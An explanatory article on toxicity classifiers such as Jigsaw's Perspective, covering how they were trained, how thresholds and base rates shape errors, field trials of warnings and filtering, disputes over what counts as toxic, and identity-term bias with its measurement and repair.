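# What toxicity classifiers taught about building contested norms into AI models

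## What is a toxicity classifier, and where were they used?

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a comment's toxicity, which roughly means how likely readers are to find it rude or hostile. Developers build one by asking people to label many thousands of comments and fitting a model to the labels. News sites, social platforms and games companies came to use such scores after February 2017, when Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released a free scoring service called Perspective. Four years later, the service was handling 500 million requests a day. It closes on 31 December 2026.

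Toxicity is a contested norm, a standard of conduct on which informed people in the affected public disagree. One reader may find a remark insulting while another finds it blunt but fair. Anyone who runs a classifier must still settle the question with a numerical score, and companies did this on live discussions for almost a decade. Developers of assistant models (language models trained to answer people's requests in conversation) face a similar task when they decide what their systems should refuse, so the earlier record is worth studying.

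### Building the Wikipedia classifier

Perspective grew out of a study of Wikipedia. It is the easiest example of how a classifier is built, because the researchers published their data and method. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017) set out to measure how often people attack one another on English Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other. The researchers had 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015, far too many for people to read.

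The researchers first took a random sample of 37,611 comments to label, but fewer than 1% were attacks, which left few examples for training. So they added 78,126 comments that users blocked for personal attacks had made around the time of each block. About 17% of those were attacks. The combined set of 115,737 comments therefore had a much higher share of attacks than Wikipedia as a whole.

The researchers hired raters, people paid or asked to label text, through the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower. Each rater had to pass a ten-question test and then answered one question about each comment: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" The researchers had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it also favours a question that hides disagreement. At least ten raters judged every comment.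 Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Other studies of abusive comments had reported similar figures.

The ten judgements of each comment then had to be combined into one label. The usual method is a majority vote, which gives a comment that six raters call an attack the same label as one that all ten call an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the proportion, so that seven votes out of ten became 0.7. Models trained on proportions did better, even at predicting the majority vote, apparently because the split among raters held information that the majority vote discarded.

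The model split each comment into runs of up to five characters, gave each run a weight, and combined the weights into a score between 0 and 1. Runs of characters worked better than whole words, probably because people misspell insults. The model's only input was the comment's text, without earlier messages in the thread or the author's history. When the training labels were the proportion of raters who called each comment an attack, the score predicted that proportion for a new comment.

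The researchers evaluated the classifier using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment (here, an attack) scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They collected 20 judgements on each of 8,000 comments, treated ten of them as the truth, and checked how well smaller groups of the remaining raters could predict it. One rater reached 0.885 and three pooled raters reached 0.955. The model reached 0.972, about the same as five pooled raters. On a stricter test, which compared the model's ranking with the exact share of raters who saw an attack, it scored between three raters and five. The researchers therefore claimed only that running the classifier over all 63 million comments was as good as having three people label each one.

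However, all of those people came from the same pool of 4,053 raters, about whom the researchers knew little. Wulczyn and colleagues warned that the raters' idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's own editors. They closed by asking, "who defines the truth for the property in question?" AUC can't be used to settle that question, because it is calculated by treating the raters' judgments as correct.

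### Thresholds and errors

To use the scores, someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which a site treats a comment as toxic. Every threshold produces both false positives, which are harmless comments that the system flags, and false negatives, which are harmful comments that it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless comments, and raising it does the reverse.

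How many innocent people a classifier wrongly flags depends heavily on how rare abuse is. Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, of which 8% are toxic, and its classifier catches 90% of the toxic ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 720 toxic comments and 460 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Harmless | 460 | 8,740 | 9,200 |
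| Total | 1,180 | 8,820 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,180 flagged comments, 460 (39%) are harmless. There are this many because the 5% error rate applies to the harmless comments, which outnumber the toxic ones by more than eleven to one. If only 1% of comments were toxic, which is close to the rate on Wikipedia, the same classifier would flag 585 comments, and 495 of them would be harmless. AUC is the same in both cases because it depends neither on the threshold nor on how common toxicity is, so a classifier with an excellent AUC can still send moderators mostly harmless comments.

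At a threshold of 0.425, the Wikipedia classifier wrongly flagged only about one harmless comment in 300, but 37% of the comments it flagged were not attacks according to the raters, and it missed 37% of the real attacks. Wulczyn and colleagues chose that threshold so that the two kinds of error would cancel out, which gives the right total when counting attacks across a whole site. They found that nearly 80% of the attacks in 2015 came from more than 9,000 people who had each made fewer than five, and that moderators warned or blocked the author within a week after only about 18% of attacks. But balancing the errors doesn't help a moderator who deletes comments one at a time, because wrongly flagging one person doesn't make up for leaving another exposed to abuse.

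A site's response to comments above the threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. The site can remove the comment, put it in a queue for a human moderator, or warn the author before the comment appears. In Coral, a commenting system that many newsrooms use, the default threshold was a Perspective score of 0.8, according to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* documentation. An author whose comment scored higher got a warning and one chance to reword it. If the new version still scored too high, it went to the moderators, who could publish or reject it.

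### Perspective at the publishers

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), a study of how Jigsaw built and ran Perspective, traces the company's interest in the problem to a meeting with women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Perspective kept the broad outline of the Wikipedia method. At least ten Crowdflower raters scored each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic", with toxicity defined as rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw replaced the earlier model, which used runs of characters, with neural networks and added separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. It built another set of models from 16 million comments shared by The New York Times, whose moderators had already accepted or rejected them. One of these models predicted whether a Times moderator would reject a comment. Other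 news outlets used it too, so the newspaper's moderation standards spread to sites that had never adopted them as policy.

Users easily misread the score. It represents how likely a reader is to see the comment as toxic, not how severe the comment is, so a comment at 0.9 may be no nastier than one at 0.7. A score of 0.8 also does not mean that four in five such comments on a given site are toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a test set split evenly between toxic and non-toxic text, a mix that no real comment section resembles. Coral nonetheless showed the number to moderators as a "Toxic Probability Score".

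The Times was the showcase customer. CNN (2017) reported in June 2017 that 14 moderators were reviewing about 12,000 comments a day by hand, and that the paper could open only 10% of its articles to comments. The Times and Jigsaw built a tool called Moderator, which sorted comments by how likely they were to be approved, so that staff could handle similar ones in batches. The paper planned to open 25% of articles to comments immediately and hoped to reach 80% by the end of the year. A year later, Adams (2018) reported on Google's company blog that the number of articles open to comments had tripled, which probably still left the paper well short of 80%. In 2021 a Times editor described the increase as "about a third", which does not fit a tripling unless the editor meant an increase *to* about a third of articles.

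That quotation comes from the press release in which Jigsaw (2021) announced the figure of 500 million daily requests. The release also includes results from other customers. The Portuguese media company Cofina said it had cut human moderation by 60% on its sports and financial papers. FACEIT, a gaming platform that used the score to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human, reported 20% fewer toxic messages. The release describes no comparison group for either number, so they are better evidence of customer satisfaction than of the classifier's effect. FACEIT's bans were also in tension with Jigsaw's own guidance. Rieder and Skop note that Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because such models will always make some mistakes.

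Perspective was free and eventually covered 18 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian and Russian (listed in Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). Jigsaw also offers free training data on its *Research* page, with about two million labelled comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017, and some 160,000 from Wikipedia. Academics used Perspective as well as publishers. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, many of which applied it to the training text or output of language models. According to them, scholars had come to treat it as the standard measure of toxicity because it was free, fast, backed by Google and already common in other papers, not because anyone had shown it to be the most valid.

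Jigsaw announced the end of its toxicity classifier in a short web notice, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company explained that AI capabilities had evolved, that there was now "less demand for a standalone tool" of this kind, and that its mission was shifting to new challenges. It stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and offered customers no help moving to a replacement.

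### What warnings, deletions and filters achieved

The cleanest test of warnings took place on Twitter in early 2021. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) randomly assigned 219,052 users who had written an offensive reply to see either a prompt asking whether they wanted to review it or no prompt. Twitter detected these replies with its own classifier, not Perspective. In a check before the trial, a majority of raters agreed that 95% of the replies it flagged were toxic.

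People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Many revisions changed little, and only about 8% of all prompted replies became less offensive. Still, over six weeks the users who saw prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the others, while their total number of replies did not fall. Some of the effect lasted after the warning, since 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group went on to write five offensive replies. (The paper's discussion section gives 20%, but the counts in its results support the lower figure.) The study, whose authors all worked for Twitter at the time, counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the prompts, so a reply reworded just enough to fall below the threshold counted as an improvement. Raters judged about a third of a sample of edited replies to be no longer toxic, which suggests that at least part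 of the gain was real.

OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for publishers, got similar results when it tested Perspective. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* describes a May 2020 trial with 50,000 users and 400,000 comments on sites including AOL and Newsweek. After a warning, 34% of users edited their comment, 36% posted it unchanged, 12% gave up, and 18% tried to get the original through another way. The share of comments that passed moderation rose by 2% to 4%. OpenWeb was selling the feature and reported the results in a blog post, but the effects are modest enough to be believable.

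The evidence for deletion is stronger, though it covers a narrower rule. Facebook used a classifier to score comments for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold, and above a higher threshold it deleted them and warned the commenters. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used these thresholds as a natural experiment on 412 million comments. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly identical, so if the commenters behave differently afterwards, the intervention is the likely cause.

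In the week after a deletion, commenters with no recent violations had about 0.12 fewer further comments hidden or deleted, roughly half the average of 0.23 for comparable commenters just under the threshold. They also commented less, but that effect faded within a month, while the improvement in conduct did not. In short threads, other people behaved better too. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on anyone. People probably agree more about what counts as a threat than about what counts as rude, so these results are weak grounds for expecting the same from deleting comments for their tone.

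The weak result for hiding has since held up on another platform, in experiments that tracked many more kinds of behaviour. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the first, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it. Most people had already seen it by then, and views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor used Perspective to score posts and comments as soon as people wrote them. It kept anything that scored 0.70 or above out of the newsfeed, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

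The only other change was a slight drop in the average toxicity of the comments users saw. They visited as often, read as much and wrote as many offensive posts as the control group. A publisher might be reassured that filtering did not drive readers away. But "offensive" here meant a high Perspective score, so the 95% figure confirms that the filter worked as designed. The trial did not measure whether neighbours found the site more pleasant.

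Grüning and Katsaros attribute the difference between hiding and deleting comments to what the author learns. Facebook told people when it had removed their comments, whereas Nextdoor didn't tell them when it had hidden theirs. The Twitter and OpenWeb results fit that explanation, since a warning only gives the author information. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly by running the same filter with and without a notice.

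### How developers train an assistant model

An assistant model begins as a language model trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further, first on requests paired with good answers, so that it learns to produce similar ones. They also collect comparisons, in which a rater, or another model in the rater's place, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and they adjust the assistant until its answers score well. The reward model is built much as a toxicity classifier is, by training a model to turn human judgements into a score, but developers use its score to shape what the assistant writes rather than to decide what happens to something a person wrote.

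Many developers also write down their standards, in documents that range from lists of forbidden uses to long statements of values. Choosing and stating these standards is called value specification. Raters can consult the document while they compare answers, and a model can grade answers against it. Models learn to refuse mostly through the same process, from examples and comparisons in which declining a dangerous request was the better answer. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it corresponds to a false positive in a classifier.

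Some companies add a guard model, a separate model that checks the assistant's inputs or outputs against a policy. Operators can often adjust a guard model's threshold, much as a newspaper could lower Coral's from 0.8 to 0.7. The assistant's own refusals have no threshold to adjust, and changing them usually takes new instructions or more training.

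## What did the classifiers count as toxic?

For its Perspective classifier, Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. An explicit definition of what a test or classifier is meant to measure is called a construct, and a measure has construct validity if good evidence shows that it captures the construct. Perspective's construct had two parts, the manner of a comment and its effect on readers, and both caused problems.

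### Two versions of the definition

The wording didn't specify whose departure counts. Jigsaw's website used "someone", while one set of its rating instructions used "you". Raters can judge from their own reaction whether a comment would make them leave, but they have to guess whether it would make someone else leave, and almost any heated comment will drive somebody away. *Critical Perspectives* (2023), which tested Perspective on deliberately difficult examples, used the broadest reading, counting a comment as toxic if any group of readers, even a minority, would probably leave.

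Hartmann and colleagues also found that the published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion, whereas under the rating scheme either was enough. A rater may find a friend's cheerful message full of swear words rude but doubt that anyone would leave over it. The message is then toxic under the rating scheme but not under the published definition. A publisher who read the definition on the website would therefore have expected the classifier to count fewer comments as toxic than it did.

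Jigsaw's instructions varied, though. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a study by Google and Jigsaw staff, used the looser form, in which a comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise" somewhat likely to make a user leave. The instructions for one of Jigsaw's public competitions still required both conditions, but the comment only had to be "somewhat likely" to make someone leave or give up on sharing their view. It is hard to say how much these differences changed the scores, because Jigsaw never documented which labels went into which version of the model.

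The additional scores for attributes such as insults, threats and profanity did little to clarify what counted as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw defined each attribute in one sentence and did not explain how the attributes related to toxicity or whether the list was complete. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023), a study of tweets about an election, found that the toxicity score correlated highly with all the other scores.

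### Does toxicity drive people away?

The second half of the definition is a claim about behaviour, so researchers can test it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did so in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, without the platforms' help. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts, to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies from 391 of them for six weeks and hid nothing from the other 351. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about toxicity.

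For English text, the extension used Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, and hid everything that scored above 0.3. One of the researchers gives the threshold as 0.2 in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Hiding this text removed 7% of what the treated group would have seen and left the rest 73% less toxic on average than what the control group saw.

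The treated group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer adverts there, which suggests that toxicity did not mainly drive people away. An index of nine kinds of engagement across the three sites fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. The treated group spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. Their own posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

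This is good evidence that toxicity doesn't reliably make people disengage, but it doesn't show that toxicity drives nobody out. A person can leave one toxic thread and keep using Facebook. The participants were also heavy users of these sites, and anyone whom abuse had already driven off Twitter was unlikely to see a recruitment advert there.

The Nextdoor trials seem to conflict with this result, because filtering there did not change how much people visited or read. The most likely reason is that Nextdoor had much less offensive content to filter. Grüning and Katsaros's figures for the control group imply that the filter would have caught only about one in 1,700 of the posts people viewed, whereas the browser extension removed 7% of content.

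People who spend less time on a site also aren't necessarily worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed some respondents more toxic posts than others, and those respondents were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, apparently out of curiosity. The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid for a future task that involved reading similar posts. There was some evidence that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one, but swearing made no detectable difference. Although a single toxicity score treats hateful and profane posts as the same kind of thing, people rated the hateful post as less entertaining than its neutral counterpart and the profane post as more entertaining.

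### What does a score of 0.8 mean?

The score is usually interpreted in terms of the training labels, which, as in the Wikipedia study, recorded the share of raters who objected to a comment. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* described the score as the chance that someone will find a comment toxic. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues similarly interpreted their threshold as the point at which three in ten raters would object.

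The score doesn't track severity because each label is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic, and "toxic" counts the same as "very toxic". A mild insult that all ten raters recognise gets a label of 1, while a vicious one that only four understand gets 0.4.

The score also isn't the share of people a comment would offend, because the raters were paid to apply a definition to isolated comments, and a newspaper's readers may react quite differently. For a comment that nobody has rated, the score is only the model's estimate, and such estimates can be systematically too high or too low. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the score does not correspond to severity, agreement among raters or how common toxicity is. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of longer comments.

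The half-toxic test set that Jigsaw used to normalise the scores makes them harder still to interpret. Suppose the normalisation works perfectly, so that exactly 80% of the comments that score 0.8 in that set are toxic. The odds are 4 to 1, and because the set began with equal numbers of each kind, those odds come entirely from the text. On a site where 8% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 8 to 92. Multiplying them by 4 gives 32 to 92, so only 26% of the comments that score 0.8 there are toxic. In general, if *s* is the score and *p* is the share of comments on the site that are toxic, the chance that a comment is toxic is

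*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)).

| Score | Half of comments toxic | 8% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 26% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 44% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 50% |

The table assumes that toxic and harmless comments on the site resemble those in the test set. Real sites differ in this too, so the only safe way to interpret a score is to label a sample of the site's own comments and compare the labels with the scores. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024), a study of posts by American legislators, did this for Detoxify and chose a threshold of 0.82. Many other researchers picked a threshold without checking it or did not report one. Even a carefully chosen threshold for Perspective could go out of date, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it.

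Jigsaw's definition of toxicity is outlasting its classifier, Perspective. *“You” Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses the definition in a prompt that tells language models to rate comments from 0 ("not toxic at all") to 100 ("extremely toxic"). This scale measures severity, so a rating of 80 can't be compared with a Perspective score of 0.8, even though the definition is the same.

### Using the score to measure incivility

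Political scientists wanted to know whether politicians were becoming less civil, and toxicity classifiers let them check millions of posts. For *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (2022), Frimer, Aujla and colleagues scored all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009 and reported a 23% increase in incivility over a decade. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* gives the reasoning behind such studies. Scholars associate incivility with rudeness, and Jigsaw's definition of toxicity mentions rudeness, so it seems "reasonable to assume" that a toxicity classifier will detect incivility.

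Gervais, Dye and Chin tested that assumption in 2025 by comparing Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with the judgements of human coders. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the best result they could get at any threshold was an F1 of 0.33. F1 combines two measures of a classifier's success. Precision is the share of flagged items that really belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

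F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a low value on either measure pulls it down sharply. The imaginary classifier in the first section caught 90% of toxic comments and was right about 61% of those it flagged, which gives an F1 of 0.73. A classifier with an F1 of 0.33 might find a third of the uncivil tweets and be wrong about two thirds of those it flags. It could also find 90% of the uncivil tweets, but then about four in five of its flags would be mistakes.

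Perspective did better on tweets when people labeled them using Jigsaw's own definition of toxicity. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski and colleagues (2021) had people label random tweets this way, and Perspective reached an F1 of 0.63 with a tuned threshold. Some of the gap between 0.63 and 0.33 may arise because the two studies used different tweets and F1 tends to fall when the category is rare. But the mismatch between toxicity and incivility probably explains much of the gap, since the same mismatch appears outside Twitter. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with human ratings of television and radio news. The correlation was 0.51 for short segments and 0.29 for whole transcripts, and Perspective could not distinguish between the lower levels of incivility.

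The 23% increase may still be real, because a classifier that is often wrong about single tweets can track a trend if its mistakes stay the same from year to year. But its mistakes may change. For example, if politicians swore more but attacked each other no more often, the score would still rise.

*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) also finds an increase, using a method better suited to the question. The researchers wrote a rubric from 0 (civil) to 3 (most uncivil) and had a language model apply it. The rubric counts criticism of policies and parties as civil, and insults, contempt and attacks on an opponent's legitimacy as uncivil. The researchers also told the model to ignore whether a claim was true. Because these choices are written down, readers can see them and disagree with them.

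### Civility or protection from group-based attack?

Even a well-defined measure of rudeness would not settle whether rudeness is the right target. *Quantifying the Spread of Online Incivility in Brazilian Politics* (2025) reviews evidence that incivility can reduce political trust, deepen polarisation and even lead to violence. It also cites studies in which incivility drew public attention to politics, encouraged people to take part and helped marginalised groups express disagreement. The paper argues that removing all incivility is neither possible nor necessarily desirable. People with a serious grievance are often angry, so a rule about tone restricts them most.

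Many people who would tolerate rudeness still want protection from attacks on groups. In *Detecting Multidimensional Political Incivility on Social Media*, Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues (2023) labelled 13,000 political tweets for impoliteness and political intolerance separately. One often occurs without the other. A furious message to a senator about a tax bill may be impolite without being intolerant. "Women are not as smart as men" contains no insult or swear word, but it demeans women. Detoxify gave that sentence a score of 0.63, so the browser experiment would have hidden it, while a site with a threshold of 0.7 would have left it up.

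A company that decides to protect groups must choose whether to treat attacks on all of them alike. Facebook treated them alike for years. In December 2020, Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly reported in the Washington Post that the company was abandoning these "race-blind" practices (*Facebook is overhauling its hate speech algorithms*). They wrote that under those practices Facebook had been more vigilant about removing slurs against White users while deleting innocuous posts by people of colour.

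The new project concentrated automated removal on what Facebook called "the worst of the worst", including slurs against Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, Business Report's reprint of the story, reports that staff gave types of attack numerical scores weighted by perceived harm. "Gay people are disgusting" now ranked above "Men are pigs" for automatic removal. A spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that the software would stop automatically flagging or removing a small subset of attacks on Americans, men and White people.

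Jigsaw's definition does little to help choose between these policies. Both sentences are rude, and whether one is more likely than the other to make readers leave depends on which readers the rater has in mind.

The symmetric rule is easier to state and predict, because the same insult gets the same treatment whoever it is aimed at. It also means a private company doesn't have to rank groups by how much protection they deserve, which would be especially awkward for a global platform because a group that is vulnerable in one country may be dominant in another. An asymmetric rule also risks looking partisan to the people it protects less. In a follow-up based on leaked documents, Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg reported that when researchers proposed a fix, Facebook staff predicted in an internal document that "conservative partners" would object.

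Facebook argued for asymmetry on the grounds that hate speech against underrepresented groups "can be the most harmful". An insult to a group that already faces discrimination or violence can add to a real threat, while the same words aimed at a secure majority may only annoy. A company with limited capacity must also set priorities, and giving every attack equal priority is itself a choice with unequal results. The leaked documents supported this last point. According to the Press Herald reprint of the follow-up, they showed that civil rights groups' complaints about which hate speech had stayed online were "largely true".

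Some of those results were errors. Nobody on either side defends deleting innocuous posts by people of colour, and a more accurate classifier could reduce such mistakes under the same rule. Removing slurs against White users was different, because the symmetric rule required it. Whether that was a poor use of the software depends partly on how much harm such slurs do, which researchers can study. It also depends on how much unequal treatment people should accept to prevent more harm, a question that researchers can't resolve through better measurement.

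## Why did naming an identity raise the score?

Perspective's most notorious error, which nobody defended, was giving high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing an identity term, a word that names a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Users had noticed this by September 2017, when Fortune (2017) reported their complaints. According to Engadget, "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while phrases like "I am a man" scored lowest. Vasserman's slides about Jigsaw's work, *Conversation—AI*, give more examples from a model trained without any correction. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, enough to trigger a warning at Coral's default threshold, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46.

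Jigsaw checked for problems in advance but missed this one. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page about the episode, explains that the model did well on its test data and that the team also audited the raters' labels for accuracy. But the model could learn the wrong lesson even if every label was correct, because the fault lay in which comments the training data contained.

### How the word became evidence

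In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the fault in their classifier to its training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If the training data had the same share of toxic comments as their test sample, about 9.6%, then about 370 of the 640 comments containing "gay" were toxic, or 58%.

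| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The last column is approximate because the published frequencies are rounded, but it shows why the model behaved as it did. If you knew only that one of these comments contained "gay", your best guess would be that it was toxic. The model had learned a real pattern in its training data, but wrongly applied it to "I am a gay man", where the rest of the sentence makes the meaning obvious.

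The model was a neural network and could in principle have learned to use the rest of the sentence, but only if ignoring it led to errors during training. Only about 270 harmless comments containing "gay" were there to cause those errors. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a short harmless sentence containing "gay" resembled the toxic examples in two ways.

The training data probably also exaggerated the association, because abuse is much rarer on Wikipedia as a whole. The frequencies above imply that "gay" was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. If that ratio held but only 1% of comments were toxic, about 11% of the comments containing the word would be toxic, rather than 58%. Adding extra abuse to a training set gives a model more examples to learn from, but it also overstates how likely a comment is to be toxic when it contains a word that abusers favour.

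### Adding harmless examples

Because harmless comments containing "gay" were rare, Dixon and colleagues added passages from Wikipedia's articles, which they assumed were harmless. They had people label 1,000 of these passages, and 99.5% were harmless. For each of the worst-affected terms, the researchers added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples down to the average for the whole dataset. They did this separately for short, medium and long texts, so that the model wouldn't keep linking the term to toxicity in short texts. The 4,620 added passages made the training set less than 4% larger.

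A model might improve simply because it has more data, so the researchers also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times to average out chance differences.

To test the models, they wrote sentence templates and filled them with 50 identity terms, producing 77,000 examples. Half were harmless, such as "I am a <IDENTITY> person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all <IDENTITY>". A model that ignores identity should make about the same number of mistakes whichever term fills the gap. For each term *t*, the researchers compared the false positive rate (FPR) on sentences containing it with the rate on the whole template set, and added up the differences:

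false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|.

| | Original | Random additions | Targeted additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed gap in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Summed gap in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

The targeted passages reduced the summed gap by 29%, while the random ones did not reduce it. The repair lowered AUC on ordinary comments by only 0.001.

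These sums are oddly large, since 50 differences between rates can't add up to more than 50. The researchers most likely added up the gaps over all ten training runs. If so, the repair reduced the typical gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate from about 15 percentage points to about 11.

Dixon and colleagues called this gap "unintended bias" and distinguished it from unfairness, which depends on how a site uses the scores. If a site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people who mention being gay lose their comments. If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones immediately, those people's comments may appear sooner than everyone else's. If the site holds all the comments and publishes them together, the bias may make no difference.

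### Three ways to rank two comments

The faulty model looked excellent by ordinary AUC, scoring 0.960. The problem didn't show up partly because only a tiny share of the test comments contained identity terms, and partly because the test set came from the same lopsided source as the training data.

Dixon and colleagues proposed a measure called pinned AUC, which combines a group's comments with an equal number from the general pool and calculates AUC on the mixture. The result depends on the test set as well as the model. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) removed half the harmless "gay" sentences from the template set and retested the original version of Perspective. Its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed.

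The same team proposed a replacement in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They divided comments into a subgroup, which mentions a particular identity, and a background, which contains everything else. AUC compares toxic comments with harmless ones, so they calculated it three times, varying whether each kind came from the subgroup or the background.

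| Measure | Toxic comment from | Harmless comment from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The model can't tell toxic from harmless comments about the group |
| Background-positive, subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC | Background | Subgroup | Harmless comments about the group score too high, causing false positives |
| Background-negative, subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC | Subgroup | Background | Toxic comments about the group score too low, causing false negatives |

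Suppose two toxic background comments score 0.7 and 0.8. Among comments that mention the subgroup, two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.75, and two toxic ones score 0.85 and 0.9. Both toxic comments in the subgroup score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1.0, and testing the model on this group alone would reveal no problem.

BPSN AUC compares each toxic background comment with each harmless subgroup comment. The toxic comment at 0.8 scores higher than both harmless ones. The toxic comment at 0.7 scores higher than the harmless one at 0.6 but not the one at 0.75. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so BPSN AUC is 0.75. To catch both toxic background comments, a site would need a threshold of 0.7 or lower, which would also flag the harmless comment at 0.75, so no single threshold classifies all six comments correctly.

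Separate thresholds for each group would solve the problem in this example, but a site would first have to work out which group each comment was about. It would also have to explain why it treated comments with the same score differently.

### Did the repair work in Perspective?

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the original version of Perspective's toxicity model with version 6, which Jigsaw had trained with added harmless text. On the templates, BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". The 0.43 was worse than guessing, because the original model usually gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher score than a toxic sentence about another group.

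The results look worse on another measure in the same paper, the average equality gap, which compares the scores of harmless sentences about a group with those of harmless background sentences. Adding 0.5 to the published figure gives the chance that a sentence about the group scores higher than a background sentence. That chance should be 50% if naming the group makes no difference.

| Term | BPSN AUC, original | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Chance of outscoring other harmless text, original | Same chance, version 6 |
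|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 85% | 91% |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 76% | 82% |

The word "gay" therefore still raised the score of nearly every harmless sentence, but by less than before, so most of those sentences scored below the toxic ones. A site that used a high threshold would have seen a large improvement, but one that sorted comments by score would still have ranked harmless comments about gay people as more toxic than other harmless comments.

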